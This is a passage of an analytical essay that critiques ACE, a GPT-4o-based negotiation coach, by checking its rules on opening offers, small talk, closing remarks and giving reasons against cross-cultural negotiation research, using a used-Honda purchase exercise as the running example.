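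The second buyer's $12,900 is a realistic price, about the average that the MBA students paid in the Honda negotiations that ended in a deal. It also lies between the two walk-away prices, so a seller following the sheet would do better to accept it than to go to the dealer. One student buyer in the transcripts opened similarly, by saying they were looking for a Honda at around $11,000 to $12,000, and settled with the seller on $13,000. Even $11,000 is too high an opening for a buyer with an approved target.

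The second buyer can avoid further errors on counteroffers by refusing to move, since an unchanged offer is always below the midpoint. The rubric-follower, starting from $10,500, has more room. If the seller is still asking for more than $13,500, the next three offers can go up to just under $12,000, $12,750 and $13,125, with the largest permitted step halving each time. Opening low has a real advantage because the buyer can look flexible while still paying less, whereas a buyer who opens honestly has little left to concede and may look stubborn.

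Many travelers try offering half the asking price in a market. Here that narrowly fails the coach's test, because the midpoint of $16,000 and $8,000 is $12,000, which is $167 above the target. If the seller bot had asked for $15,000, the coach would have approved an offer of half, or $7,500, but the bot would have refused to discuss it. No asking price makes an offer of half acceptable to both, because the coach accepts it only when the asking price is at most about $15,777, and the bot only when it is at least $16,000.

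The marks also depend heavily on the order of the offers. A buyer who offers $10,500 before hearing the seller's $16,000 is marked as making no mistake, while a buyer who makes the same offer after hearing it is marked as making two, although the prices are the same. The only good justification for this difference is that a low offer made first would pull the seller's opening down. If it would not, the first buyer's $10,500 was just as inadequate as the second's. By the midpoint formula, an opening at 90% of the target is low enough only if the seller answers with no more than 110% of the target, about $13,017 here.

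### Who usually names the first price

In most sales, the seller makes the first offer, for example with a price tag. For *Finding Potential Speed Bumps and Pitfalls in Buyer–Seller Negotiations in Twenty Cultures*, Graham, Mahdavi and Fatehi-Rad (2020) collected data over 36 years from 1,198 businesspeople playing the same three-product bargaining game. They remark that in negotiations between buyers and sellers generally, sellers "almost always make first offers". They give no count to support this, but they had run the game with 160 Americans as well as with Japanese, Brazilians, Iranians and others, and they make no exception for the United States.

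So the Honda buyer who waits for a price is following a common practice. The rule asks buyers to do something unusual almost anywhere, presumably including the United States, though an unusual move can still be a good one.

Most pawnbrokers also let the customer name a price first, according to an economist's finding that Columbia professor Adam Galinsky described to Columbia Business School. Pawnbrokers know more than their customers about what things are worth, and a customer may ask for far too little. Galinsky, who has studied first offers for many years, strongly favors going first in general, but only for negotiators who know what the item is worth to the market, to themselves, and to the other side.

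The Honda buyer knows the first two. Galinsky illustrates what can go wrong without the third with the sale of a 1970 Ford Thunderbird. The seller would feel lucky to get $300, while the buyer is a collector who would otherwise have to spend at least $2,000 on the parts. A seller who opens at the guidebook price gives away most of that value. In such cases, Galinsky advises asking questions before making an offer.

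This risk is small for the Honda. Similar cars sell for at least $11,000, so a buyer who opens at $10,500 is unlikely to offer more than the seller would have asked for. ACE's rule suits this exercise well, but it suits an antique or a freelance contract much less well. Neither the rule nor ACE's comment on the sample conversation mentions Galinsky's conditions.

Going first can also backfire by revealing the opener's preferences. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports two experiments in which some opening offers revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on one of the issues. Going first brought the usual advantage when the offer covered only issues on which the parties' interests conflicted, but it became a disadvantage when the offer revealed a shared preference, because the recipient could exploit that information. Self-interested recipients exploited it more than cooperative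 ones.

The Honda exercise has a shared preference of this kind, even though ACE treats it as a negotiation about price alone. The buyer needs a car today, and the seller has two hours to get to a Volkswagen dealer, so both want to close the deal today. If the buyer opens with "$10,500, and I can take it now", a shrewd seller could pretend that today is inconvenient and ask for more money to agree to it.

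In Japan, who is buying may matter more than who speaks first. Graham and colleagues describe Japanese sellers as giving long presentations and then deferring to the buyer, because they trust the buyer to take care of them in the long run. In an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Brazilian, Japanese, and American Business Negotiations*, Graham (1983) found that outcomes between Japanese businesspeople depended mainly on who was buying and who was selling, while a problem-solving approach mattered most among Americans.

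The later data are consistent with this. On a scale where 0 means no link, the link between being the buyer and earning a higher profit was 0.43 in Japan, 0.19 in the United States and 0.05 in Brazil. If Japanese buyers already get good terms because of their position, naming a low price early may gain them little. It could even hurt them if the seller concludes that the buyer does not intend to look after the seller's interests.

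That last step is a guess, and the evidence for the earlier steps is limited. The Japanese figure comes from 44 people. Graham and colleagues expected the buyer's advantage to be greater in cultures that put relationships ahead of transactions, but they did not find this pattern across the twenty groups. The link was as strong in Mexico as in Japan, and close to zero in Iran.

### How far the first price is from the last

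A buyer abroad needs to know how much padding a first price normally contains. Kyoto University's *Management Communication 06* (2021), a set of lecture slides, teaches that opening prices are close to the final price where people do not expect to bargain, as in Australia and Sweden, and that one should expect a lot of bargaining in Russia, Egypt and China. The slides also give a rule of thumb that a long history of bartering means hard negotiation, but warn that it won't always work. Abramson's experience of padded openings in China is consistent with what the slides teach about that country.

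Measurements are harder to find than advice. Graham (1985), in *The Influence of Culture on the Process of Business Negotiations*, videotaped three pairs of negotiators each from the United States, Japan and Brazil. Graham presented the differences as hypotheses for later work to test, and nine pairs can support little more than that.

The twenty-culture study by Graham and colleagues is much larger, but its videotaped part has only six negotiators from each of fifteen groups. The researchers sorted the negotiators' statements into eleven types, such as promises, threats and questions, and counted silences, interruptions and uses of the word "no". None of these measures how far the first price was from the last. In their literature review, they cite Gelfand and Christakopoulou's *Culture and Negotiator Cognition* (1999), which compares individualistic and collectivistic cultures, as evidence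 that culture influences extreme offers. A coach needs a figure for how low an opening can go before a particular kind of seller stops taking the buyer seriously, and even a well-established difference of this kind would not provide one.

General ideas about which nations bargain hard can't safely fill the gap either. In questionnaires collected by Graham and colleagues, participants rated their own approach on a scale from self-interested to problem-solving, with a maximum score of 15. Americans averaged 9.6, Russians 11.4 and people from Tianjin in northern China 12.4. These scores make "expect to negotiate hard" look too simple, but they don't refute the Kyoto slides, because people can pad their opening offers and still think they are solving a shared problem. Graham and colleagues also point out that studies comparing Chinese and American negotiators have reached opposite conclusions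 about which group is more competitive, and that their own four samples from Greater China differ from one another.

One of Galinsky's stories shows what happens to ACE's formula when opening offers are heavily padded. At a bazaar, a seller asked for $10,000 for two rugs. Galinsky knew roughly what rugs cost in the United States, considered the price absurd, and countered with an equally absurd $100. The seller came down to $5,000, and they settled on $1,500, which Galinsky regards as a great deal.

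ACE would have marked Galinsky's $100 offer as too high. For a buyer with a target of $1,500, the midpoint formula gives a maximum opening offer of minus $7,000. The formula gives a negative number whenever the seller asks for more than twice the buyer's target. In the Honda exercise, the seller would have to ask for more than $23,667, which no reasonable seller would do. In some bazaars, asking for more than twice the buyer's target may be a normal way to start.

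ACE's opening rule can therefore be too aggressive or too timid, depending on the culture. A seller who expects the first price to be close to the last may find the recommended offer strange or rude. But the version for buyers who go first is too timid when sellers pad their prices heavily. A rug buyer with a target of $1,500 would open at $1,350, leaving only $150 before reaching the target, which a seller used to long haggling might see as the middle of the process. The rule's level of aggression happens to suit a used car with a well-known market range.

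Some textbooks also treat the question as unsettled. *Making Offers and Other Concessions*, a chapter on negotiation for law students, leaves readers to decide whether to go first and whether a first offer should be extreme, modestly favorable, exactly what one expects, or calculated to be fair to everyone. ACE would mark at least the last two as mistakes.

### What the experiments support

The best defense of ACE's rules is that they work regardless of what people are used to. The most thorough test of this is *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Galinsky is a coauthor.

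They report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Positive values mean a better outcome for the person making the offer.

| Effect | Studies | Average g | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going first, on the price | 28 | 0.42 | Between −0.13 and 0.32, depending on the method |
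| Opening ambitiously instead of moderately, on the price | 38 | 1.14 | 0.56 by one method, with a margin from −0.02 to 1.19 |
| Opening ambitiously, on the chance of a deal | 7 | −0.42 | Still about −0.42 |
| Opening ambitiously, on the other side's satisfaction | 15 | −0.40 | Still −0.34 or worse |

Publication bias arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished, which makes the effect look larger in print than it is. After the correction in the last column, ACE's advice to name a price first has weak support, since several of the estimates are close to zero. Its advice to open ambitiously has better support, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The estimates for the two drawbacks hardly change.

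ACE's comment that research favors speaking first was a fair summary of the published literature when ACE appeared in 2024, but it now needs qualifying. Petrowsky and colleagues still advise negotiators in general to go first and be ambitious, while staying aware of the risks. They found no sign that researchers had manipulated data to reach statistical significance, and they conclude that the benefits are real and at least small to moderate.

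They also estimate from the uncorrected averages that going first would help about 60 negotiators in 100, and an ambitious opening about 75. But the results vary widely. They expect most true effects of going first to fall between −0.32 and 1.16, so it does harm in some settings.

ACE's setting is favorable to its rules because the buyer and seller of a used Honda negotiate only the price. The effects on price were larger in negotiations over a single issue (1.17) than in those over three or more (0.71). The objection that real business deals are more complicated is a good one for those deals, but it doesn't apply to used-car sales.

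Other features of the research make the benefits look better than they might be in practice:

- The price results count only negotiations that ended in a deal. If an ambitious buyer drives the seller away, that buyer drops out of the average.
- The benefit of an ambitious opening depends on what the experimenters compared it with. Petrowsky and colleagues calculate that each additional 1% of difference between the high and the low opening adds about 0.045 to the effect. The 1.14 is therefore partly a product of how far apart researchers chose to set their numbers.
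- Of the 374 results, 357 come from one-time encounters, and 366 from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. The participants seldom had to face each other again.

The team also ran two new experiments to learn why first offers have these effects. In the simpler one, 1,052 people in the United States played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened with one of four offers, ranging from $21 million to $36 million, and each buyer then made up to four counteroffers. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, an anchoring effect. They also led people to expect an impasse and to think worse of the relationship.

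These two consequences had different causes. A high price affected people's counteroffers by making them think of the plant's good points. It affected their view of the relationship and whether they expected a deal mainly by making them angry. Buyers in the experiment could be annoyed with the seller and still move toward the seller's number. This helps explain how a tactic can get a better price on average while also causing more deals to fall through.

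The experiment tested high openings by sellers, whereas ACE coaches buyers on low openings. The same logic should apply in reverse, but the difference is a reason not to apply the experiment's exact figures to the Honda.

### An anchor that works and an opening that gives offense

Galinsky and several colleagues tested whether making the first offer is an advantage outside the West. Buyers and sellers in Thailand negotiated the price of a pharmaceutical plant, and according to Columbia Business School, whoever made the first offer got the better agreement. The advantage also appeared in other studies from the same project, both when the negotiation covered several issues and when the person going first was in a much weaker position.

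This is good evidence that anchoring is not peculiar to Americans, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Defenders of ACE can fairly say that a Thai buyer who waits for the seller to make the first offer may be giving something up, just as an American buyer may.

The Thai result concerns whether an anchor influences people, not whether a Thai seller would tolerate the opening that ACE recommends. If the Thai negotiators chose their own opening prices, as people usually do in such exercises, they could choose ones that seemed reasonable to someone else in Thailand, whereas ACE's user gets the number from a formula. The school reports the quality of the agreement, which does not measure how many sellers would have walked away from a lower offer or gone home angry.

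Petrowsky and colleagues write that an ambitious first offer can offend when it violates the other side's expectations. If the Kyoto slides are right, offering $10,500 for a car advertised at $14,000 might be ordinary in Cairo and odd in Stockholm. The offer could anchor the negotiation in both cities but get the buyer a cheaper car in only one. Galinsky's own advice allows for this, because he suggests asking whether an offer would make you lose face in front of a third party, and people in different places will give different answers for the same number.

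A meta-analysis could test whether ambitious opening offers cause more trouble in some cultures than in others. In their article, Petrowsky and colleagues report such comparisons only for the complexity of the negotiation, and they put the results for other factors in an online supplement. They treat culture as an open question in the article. Of the 90 studies, 77 used samples from Western societies, and they warn that the effects and their causes might differ substantially elsewhere. They suggest, for example, that assertive openings could work better in "loose" societies, which have fewer and less strict social norms.

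A firm answer would be hard to get from the existing studies in any case. According to the authors, their statistical method needs at least 20 to 40 studies to test reliably whether a factor changes an effect. Only 13 studies are non-Western, and they are spread across several outcomes and presumably several countries. A cultural difference would matter most for the chance of a deal, but only seven studies of any kind measured how ambitious openings affect that chance.

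How much that difference would matter depends on the buyer's alternative. Suppose a moderate opening always gets the Honda for $13,000. An ambitious one gets it for $12,700 but sometimes makes the seller walk away, and the buyer then pays $13,500 for the Ford. The $300 saving is hypothetical, but close to what ACE's users gained on the sublet when they bargained with software that could not take offense. If the buyer cares only about money, the ambitious opening is worth the risk as long as fewer than three in eight sellers walk away. If the buyer also values the Honda at $1,000 more than the Ford, the limit falls to one in six.

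Those generous limits help explain why the American advice is popular for one-off purchases. A buyer could offend quite a few strangers and still come out ahead. But Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that where the relationship matters most, negotiators should consider making a more modest first offer or waiting for the other side to begin. The Honda seller is "a friend of a friend of a friend", so an insult would probably do the buyer little harm. The same opening to someone the buyer will deal with again, such as a landlord, a regular supplier or a future colleague, would put more at risk than one deal. ACE's formulas have no term for either the relationship or the chance that the seller will walk away.

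## Small talk at the start and modesty at the close

Two of ACE's rules are mainly about the seller's feelings, which its price formulas do not take into account. The first, breaking the ice, requires the buyer to spend the first turn on social remarks unrelated to the negotiation. The second requires the buyer, in the last two turns, to acknowledge the seller's skill or recount their own concessions, and not to celebrate or imply that they got the better deal. The MBA students broke these two rules at a higher rate than any of the others.

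### A short answer about last night's game

In ACE's sample conversation, the AI seller remarks on the beautiful day and asks whether the user caught the game last night. The user replies, "No, I was busy with work." ACE marks this as a failure to break the ice. It recommends brief small talk, such as praising the item for sale or asking about the seller's day, because rapport tends to make people more open and cooperative. Its suggested replacement begins "Hey there! How have you been?", mentions being swamped with work and asks how the seller's week is going.

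The user's reply was curt, and an instructor could fairly suggest adding "How about you?" But it wasn't a mistake under the rule as Shea and colleagues define it, because the user spent the first turn on a social remark unrelated to the car. The remark even drew sympathy from the seller about demanding jobs. ACE seems to apply a stricter rule, something like "show interest in the other person", which may be good advice but isn't required by the definition.

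ACE's comment also conflicts with the definition. Praise for the Honda is a remark about the item for sale, so a buyer who followed the comment could break the rule. Such praise would also be an odd lead-in to an offer below the price of any similar car.

The overfamiliar greeting probably comes from ACE's prompts. One of the handwritten examples that teach GPT-4o to rewrite messages changes a buyer's inquiry about a Honda to "Hey! It has been a long time". The seller in the exercise is a friend of a friend of a friend, so "How have you been?" implies that the two already know each other, which they may not. The replacement also does not answer the seller's question about the game.

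### Whether rapport gets a better deal

The icebreaking rule assumes that rapport helps, that one turn is enough to build it, and that a particular kind of chat counts. The first assumption has the best evidence. Shea and colleagues cite no study to support the rule, but Michael Morris, one of ACE's creators, had worked on the question two decades earlier.

In their first experiment in *Schmooze or Lose* (2002), Morris, Nadler and colleagues compared negotiations by e-mail with negotiations in person. The clearest difference was that people exchanged less personal information by e-mail, and so had less chance to establish rapport. According to their 2000 working paper, e-mail negotiators also asked fewer clarifying questions, but made more complex offers that covered several issues at once. In a second experiment, half of the pairs had a short, strictly non-business phone call before they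 started e-mailing. These pairs felt more rapport, planned to be more trusting but no less ambitious, and had better economic and social outcomes.

This evidence is relevant because ACE's users also negotiate by text. But a phone call is a much stronger treatment than one typed line. The other pairs had no call, so some of the benefit may have come from hearing a human voice rather than from the small talk.

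The economic benefit may not carry over to the Honda either. Rapport could help the buyer and seller discover the bicycle rack, but when price is the only issue, it can benefit both economically only by preventing an impasse. In the MBA class, 13 of the 14 pairs who bargained over the Honda reached a deal, so there was only one impasse to prevent.

According to UC Davis School of Law's *Small Talking Your Way to Success*, Janice Nadler, one of Morris's coauthors, also studied small talk among law students negotiating the purchase of a new car by e-mail. In *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology*, Nadler argues that rapport is a "social tranquilizer" that keeps negotiators from becoming agitated, and she compares small talk to the cup of tea that a Persian rug merchant insists on before discussing business. This is a good argument for small talk where tempers might flare. The custom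 is also much older than American business schools.

*Chatting Before Negotiations Benefits Men More Than Women*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the closest test of the user's reply about the game, an experiment by Shaughnessy, Mislin and Hentschel. Participants read a transcript of a job negotiation in which the candidate, called either Joseph or JoAnna, chatted with the hiring manager or gave polite one-word replies to the manager's small talk. They then chose a final offer, worth up to 1,250 points. Chatting made both candidates more likable, but only Joseph received a better offer when he chatted.

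The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Body Language in the Negotiation Process and the Impact of Gender* reports the researchers' suggestion that people already expect women to be sociable and so may not punish them for a minor lapse like skipping small talk. The participants read about a negotiation instead of taking part in one, so the result may not hold in a real negotiation. But it matters for ACE because Shea and colleagues present the coach partly as a way to help women, who they say often lack access to negotiation training. If the finding holds, the icebreaking rule would make women better liked without getting them better terms. ACE's published results don't separate men's prices from women's.

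Morris and colleagues' working paper also reports that the phone call helped primarily in pairs of one man and one woman. The abstract of the 2002 version doesn't mention this. So the value of small talk seems to depend on who is talking to whom, even within one country.

ACE gives mixed signals on whether friendliness gets a buyer a lower price. The prompt GPT-4o uses to write overall comments on a conversation states that firm, tough communication brings better economic results than warmth. Shea and colleagues support this by citing *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019). A buyer could reasonably make friendly small talk and still be firm about the price, but ACE's experiment did not test that combination separately from the other rules.

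There is much less evidence from outside the United States on whether rapport helps. *Culture, Trust, and Negotiation* reports a survey of MBA students in which Indians and Americans defined trust in much the same way but differed over when it is appropriate in a negotiation. The researchers expected trust between negotiators to be high in the United States and low in India. If they were right, an Indian seller might like the buyer more after a friendly opening but be no more willing to reveal what they would accept. This is a guess, which could be tested by running a version of the phone-call experiment in both countries.

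### How long it takes, and what counts

The Harvard Program on Negotiation, which popularized *Getting to Yes*, advises against a fixed rule on small talk. Its piece *Does Small Talk in Negotiation Offer Big Gains?* says that New York investment bankers are much less likely than Texas oil executives to start with small talk, and suggests watching what the host does. An offer of coffee invites conversation, but a host who points straight to a chair may find small talk irritating.

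The same article tells of a diplomat who, after more than a week of slow treaty talks, mentioned having to fly home on Friday for an evening at the opera. Both sides turned out to dislike opera and to want to keep their spouses happy, and they signed an agreement by Friday afternoon. This is only an anecdote, but it shows a gap in ACE's rule, which credits social conversation only in the first turn.

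One turn of small talk is far too little for some counterparts. For *3-D Negotiation in a Business Context*, Kobayashi and Viswat interviewed 32 American and 16 Japanese businessmen about dealing with each other. One American said that joint projects with Japanese partners required getting to know them personally, by socializing or sharing hobbies, and that it didn't work to get down to business "too soon, as we do with Americans". By this account, Americans ordinarily start quickly, and an MBA student who skips the icebreaker is following American practice.

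The interviewees also described differences within the United States. A New Yorker spent a lot of time on greetings with Southerners, and even more with foreigners who valued relationships. A Japanese businessman turned to business sooner in New York than in Los Angeles. Kobayashi and Viswat interviewed only men and adjusted their questions to how culturally sensitive each man seemed, so the interviews can illustrate these habits without showing how common they are.

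Figures on this subject usually come from a survey that Jeswald Salacuse reported in *Ten Ways That Culture Affects Negotiating Style* (1998), which is also the basis for Tufts Magazine's list of ten differences. One scale measured whether people's goal was a contract or a relationship. *The Top Ten Ways That Culture Can Affect International Negotiations* (Ivey Business Journal, 2004), Salacuse's later account based on more than 400 people, reports that 74% of the Spanish respondents but only 33% of the Indians wanted a contract. He uses this difference to explain why some Asian negotiators spend more time on the preliminaries, while North Americans want to rush through them. He also warns that trying to build a relationship with someone who just wants a contract may waste everyone's time.

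A larger study casts doubt on the link between wanting a relationship and wanting a long introduction. In *Cultural tendencies in negotiation*, Metcalf, Bird and colleagues used Salacuse's scales to survey 1,189 businesspeople and students with business experience in five countries. They also collected the standard advice about each country from published guides. The scale for negotiating goals runs from 1, for a contract, to 5, for a relationship.

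| Country | What the guides say | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Finns start business right away, without small talk | 3.57 |
| United States | Build rapport quickly, then negotiate | 2.90 |
| India | Business is personal and leisurely | 2.76 |
| Mexico | Mexicans seek long-term relationships | 2.61 |
| Turkey | Establish relationships before negotiating | 1.98 |

Finns cared most about the relationship and Turks cared most about the contract. This order is nearly the reverse of what the guides suggest, since they describe Finns as skipping small talk and Turks as needing a relationship before they will negotiate.

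The survey asked about goals, not about how people open a meeting, so it doesn't prove the guides wrong about small talk. A Finn might build a relationship by delivering on time, while a Turk might spend two hours over tea to get a signature. But the results do mean that a coach can't tell how long to chat from whether a country counts as "relationship-oriented".

The averages also hide wide variation within countries. In India, 39% preferred a contract and 34% a relationship. Salacuse had found that Indians were the most likely of his twelve nationalities to report low sensitivity to time. Metcalf and colleagues also found this among their five nationalities, with 15% of Indians reporting low sensitivity, but Indians were also the most likely to report high sensitivity, at 59%. A buyer who planned a leisurely opening for an Indian seller would probably have misjudged most of the people in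 that sample.

On small talk, Salacuse describes formal negotiators as people who use titles, avoid personal anecdotes and don't ask about private or family life. He says that Germans have a reputation for being more formal than Americans, and that a Japanese negotiator would find it disrespectful to be called by their first name at a first meeting. He advises starting formally and relaxing if the situation allows it. ACE's "Hey there!" starts informally, so if the seller turns out to be formal, the user has already used the wrong tone.

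ACE is also poorly equipped for practicing anything longer. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the seller bot won't raise the price if the user won't discuss it, so the bot can't show when a host's patience with small talk has run out. ACE also doesn't retain earlier sessions, so someone preparing for a relationship that takes several meetings would have to introduce themselves again every time.

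### Why a quick yes can disappoint

The closing rule is based on the idea that people judge a deal partly by how hard they had to work for it. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes the original demonstration, by Adam Galinsky and colleagues. People imagined making an offer for an Oriental rug. In one version, the store owner accepted it immediately. In the other, the two sides traded offers before settling on the same price. The buyers whose offer was accepted immediately were much less satisfied, because they thought about the better price they could have had.

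A seller who hears "Yeah sounds good", the user's last line in the sample conversation, might wonder whether the buyer would have paid more. ACE advises the user to prevent this by expressing pain at their own "extensive concessions" and saying that the seller drives a hard bargain. According to its comment, this will make the seller feel committed to the deal and willing to negotiate again.

The rug experiment doesn't go that far, because Galinsky and colleagues varied whether there was any bargaining, not what anyone said afterward. Their result supports making the other side bargain for the price, which ACE's users already do by conceding slowly. In the sample conversation, the seller came down from $16,000 to $13,500 over several rounds, so there was no sudden acceptance to regret. A pained remark might still help by suggesting that the buyer couldn't pay more, but Shea and colleagues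 cite no study of this, and their experiment had no human sellers whose commitment they could measure.

A quick yes doesn't disappoint everyone, either. Kray and Gelfand gave 34 undergraduates a similar story about a $50,000 job offer. In one version, the employer agreed to that salary at once, and in the other, the two sides reached it after 20 minutes of haggling. Women reported more relief after the immediate yes (5.33 on a seven-point scale, against 4.00 after haggling). Men reported less relief after the immediate yes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

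Each of these groups had about nine people, so the experiment alone is weak evidence. In a second experiment, with 135 students, women cared more about the relationship with the employer than about winning or looking tough. Men and women differed in this way only when the instructions didn't make clear whether hard bargaining was appropriate. In a third experiment, men and women reacted similarly to a quick acceptance when the norms were clear.

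This suggests that a seller's reaction to a quick yes might depend on culture. The seller may feel cheated where everyone expects to haggle, but glad to have avoided it where haggling is rare. Where it is rare, a buyer who then complains about the painful price would bring back the unpleasantness the seller thought they had escaped. Kray and Gelfand did not compare countries, so this remains a hypothesis.

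### "I still need to see the car"

When the seller accepts $13,500 and asks whether they have a deal, the user says yes. ACE rewrites this as a tentative answer in which the user calls the decision tough, says that the seller has "really driven a hard bargain", and adds that the two can probably go ahead, "but I still need to see the car in person".

The compliment is true in this case, because the buyer has spent every dollar they had and the seller could hardly have bargained harder. But the rule requires the same kind of closing whatever the price. If the buyer had got the Honda for $12,600, just $100 above the seller's minimum, "you drive a hard bargain" would be flattery meant to keep the seller from noticing how badly they had done. The tactic would also be most useful then, because a seller who did well needs no consoling. Recounting the buyer's concessions is a more honest way to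 satisfy the rule, since "I started at $10,500 and came up $2,100" is true whether or not the seller got a good deal.

Sellers who know the ritual may take the compliment as simple courtesy. Others may find a complaint about the price unpleasant, even if they like the modesty. In *Cultural variation in response to strategic emotions in negotiations*, Kopelman and Rosette (2007) expected East Asian negotiators who valued humility and deference to respond better to positive emotion than to negative. East Asian MBA students and Hong Kong executives were both more likely to accept an offer from someone who displayed positive emotion. The Hong Kong executives were also less likely than Israeli ones to accept an offer that came with negative emotion.

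This is the closest thing to a cross-cultural test of ACE's closing advice, but the comparison is loose. The emotion came with an offer that the other side could still refuse, whereas ACE's buyer expresses pain after the price is settled. The buyer is also unhappy about their own concessions rather than angry with the seller. Still, the result is a reason to prefer ACE's praise to its expression of pain when the counterpart values deference.

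The request to see the car is a bigger problem than the tone. Inspecting a used car is sensible, but buyers usually do it before agreeing on a price. One of the MBA students asked for a test drive, said the car was pretty good, and only then offered $12,500 to buy it that day. In ACE's version the inspection comes last, so any scratch becomes a reason to reopen the price. The seller has two hours to reach the Volkswagen dealer and might reasonably trade the Honda in for $12,500 rather than wait for a buyer who wants to "arrange a time". The buyer also needs a car today.

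The closing rule doesn't call for an inspection, so GPT-4o appears to have added it. A closing such as "You drive a hard bargain, but yes, we have a deal" would satisfy the rule without risking the agreement. ACE doesn't check whether a rewritten message still accepts the deal.

### What an agreement settles

How badly the seller takes the new condition depends on what they think an agreement is. In Salacuse's account, Americans treat the contract as the deal, so they want it to cover every eventuality and expect bargaining to end when it is signed. Chinese negotiators see the signing as the start of a working relationship. They prefer general principles because they expect to rely on that relationship if something unforeseen happens, and they may take the American wish for detail as a lack of confidence in it.

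Salacuse's own figures don't fit a division between East and West. Overall, 78% of his respondents preferred a specific agreement. General agreements appealed to 11% of the English but to 45.5% of both the Japanese and the Germans. He also reports that some experienced executives think power explains the difference better than culture does, because the stronger party wants the terms fixed and the weaker one wants room to get out of the deal. Metcalf and colleagues found no significant difference in average preference between any two of the five countries they studied, though these did not include China or Japan.

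People within the same country also disagree a lot. Friedman, Pinkley and colleagues, in *Implicit Theories of Negotiation*, distinguish people with a "fixed" view of agreements, who worry about later changes and may see them as a breach of integrity, from people with a "fluid" view, who expect to adjust the terms as circumstances change. They developed a questionnaire to measure these views, using three samples from the United States and three from China, and they treat the difference as one between individuals. Some of their examples of fluid agreements are American, such as the "living contracts" that some unions and employers keep revising.

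Someone with a fixed view would probably hear ACE's closing line as backing out. Someone with a fluid view might not mind, but would still have little reason to expect an ongoing relationship with the buyer of a used car. The line would make more sense from a company choosing a supplier, since visiting the factory could be a normal step after agreeing on a price.

People can also disagree about whether they have reached an agreement. *Why the US and China See Negotiations Differently* (Wei, 2019) discusses the breakdown of trade talks in May 2019, when the US government accused China of walking back points the two sides had already addressed. China's lead negotiator, Liu He, replied that there was no final agreement yet, so revising the text was not walking anything back. Governments have reasons to describe such a dispute in whatever way suits them, so it is poor evidence about ordinary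 Chinese or American bargainers. But the Honda seller and ACE's buyer could have the same argument if the seller thought the price was settled and the buyer thought nothing was final before seeing the car.

Friedman and colleagues note that researchers know little about what happens after a negotiation, because most experiments stop at the deal. They expect people with a fixed view to care less about how satisfied the other side is afterward, because such people assume the other side will simply carry out the deal. ACE's claim that a modest closing leaves the seller committed and willing to negotiate again concerns this period. Testing it would mean bringing the same buyers and sellers back for a second deal, in more than one country.

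## Sharing information, giving reasons and sounding firm

Between the small talk and the closing, ACE coaches buyers on how to talk about the price. One of its eight rules requires buyers to give a reason with each of their first four offers. In its comments on the whole conversation, it also advises them to sound firm, avoid apologies and mention an alternative. Shea and colleagues have no error category for failing to ask what the seller needs or to say what the buyer needs. Courses on integrative bargaining treat asking about and sharing needs as central skills, because the parties have to learn each other's priorities before they can trade.

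### Reasons, questions and bluffs

The rubric counts any reasoning that supports a price as a reason, but the prompt GPT-4o uses to check for one requires something related to the item, such as a feature of the car or a range of prices, with exceptions such as friendship. When a reason is missing, ACE's model comment recommends explanations such as a tight budget or eagerness to reach a deal, so a buyer who followed it could fail the check again.

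Admitting eagerness is also risky. ACE's rewrite of the user's second offer includes "I really want to make this deal work", but the prompt for the overall comments includes advice that buyers should project that they don't need a car. A seller who hears how much the buyer wants the deal is unlikely to believe that the buyer can do without it.

According to ACE's preparation feedback, a very low opening with a compelling reason can "come across as principled bargaining rather than greed or ignorance". The rule about giving reasons therefore exists partly to prevent the offense that ACE's own opening formula might cause. That is plausible, and it might matter most where people expect moderate openings, but ACE's experiment didn't test reasons separately. The MBA students also needed this lesson less than most of ACE's other lessons, since they gave a reason with 87 of 112 offers.

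ACE asks users to plan some questions, mainly to apply pressure. Its feedback recommends questions that reveal how far the user can push the seller, or that make the seller more reasonable "by raising issues such as your relative ages or wealth levels". Many Americans would find it rude if a stranger buying their car asked how rich they were. The formal negotiators Salacuse describes, who don't ask about private life, would probably find it even ruder.

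The advice on firmness has a different problem. In the sample conversation, the user has $13,500 but says, "Sorry the most I can do is $13,100." ACE recommends "My budget is capped at $13,100" instead. Both statements are false, but the firmer one makes a specific claim about the user's finances. The user then offers $13,300 and later $13,500, so a seller who had heard about the cap would have seen the user exceed it twice. ACE still praises the user for "sticking to your budget".

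ACE's suggestion to tell the seller that the user is considering another car within budget is more honest, because the user does have a Ford in mind that fits the budget. The prompt behind this comment goes further and tells buyers to project "a perfectly good alternative", although this buyer dislikes Fords and the color of this one. The tactic may also be less effective with some sellers, because the Japanese negotiators in Brett and Okumura's experiment did not see alternatives as a source of power in the way the Americans did.

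### Asking and answering

Suppose the Honda buyer asks about the bicycle rack, and the buyer and seller tell each other what it is worth to them. Both can then see that it should be included in the sale.

Sharing information is the direct route to joint gains, but it depends on trust, because a seller who learns that the rack is worth $250 to the buyer could demand $240 for it. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, describe a general sequence in which trust leads negotiators to share information, they learn from it which trades would benefit both sides, and they then propose those trades.

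Sharing information may carry less risk of exploitation than people fear. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990) found in *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* that sharing information appeared to make agreements more efficient, and that differences in how much each side shared did not affect how they divided the gains. According to the Association for Psychological Science, however, recipients in the first-mover experiments exploited revealing opening offers, so the researchers who ran them advise limiting first offers to issues on which the parties' interests conflict, especially with a selfish counterpart. Sharing information seems safer when both sides do it than when one side reveals it at the start.

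### Learning priorities from offers

A buyer can also learn how much the seller values the rack without asking. If the seller offers the Honda for $13,200 alone or $13,260 with the rack, the buyer can infer that the seller would part with the rack for $60. Concessions also give information, since a seller who throws in the rack before lowering the price shows that they care more about the price.

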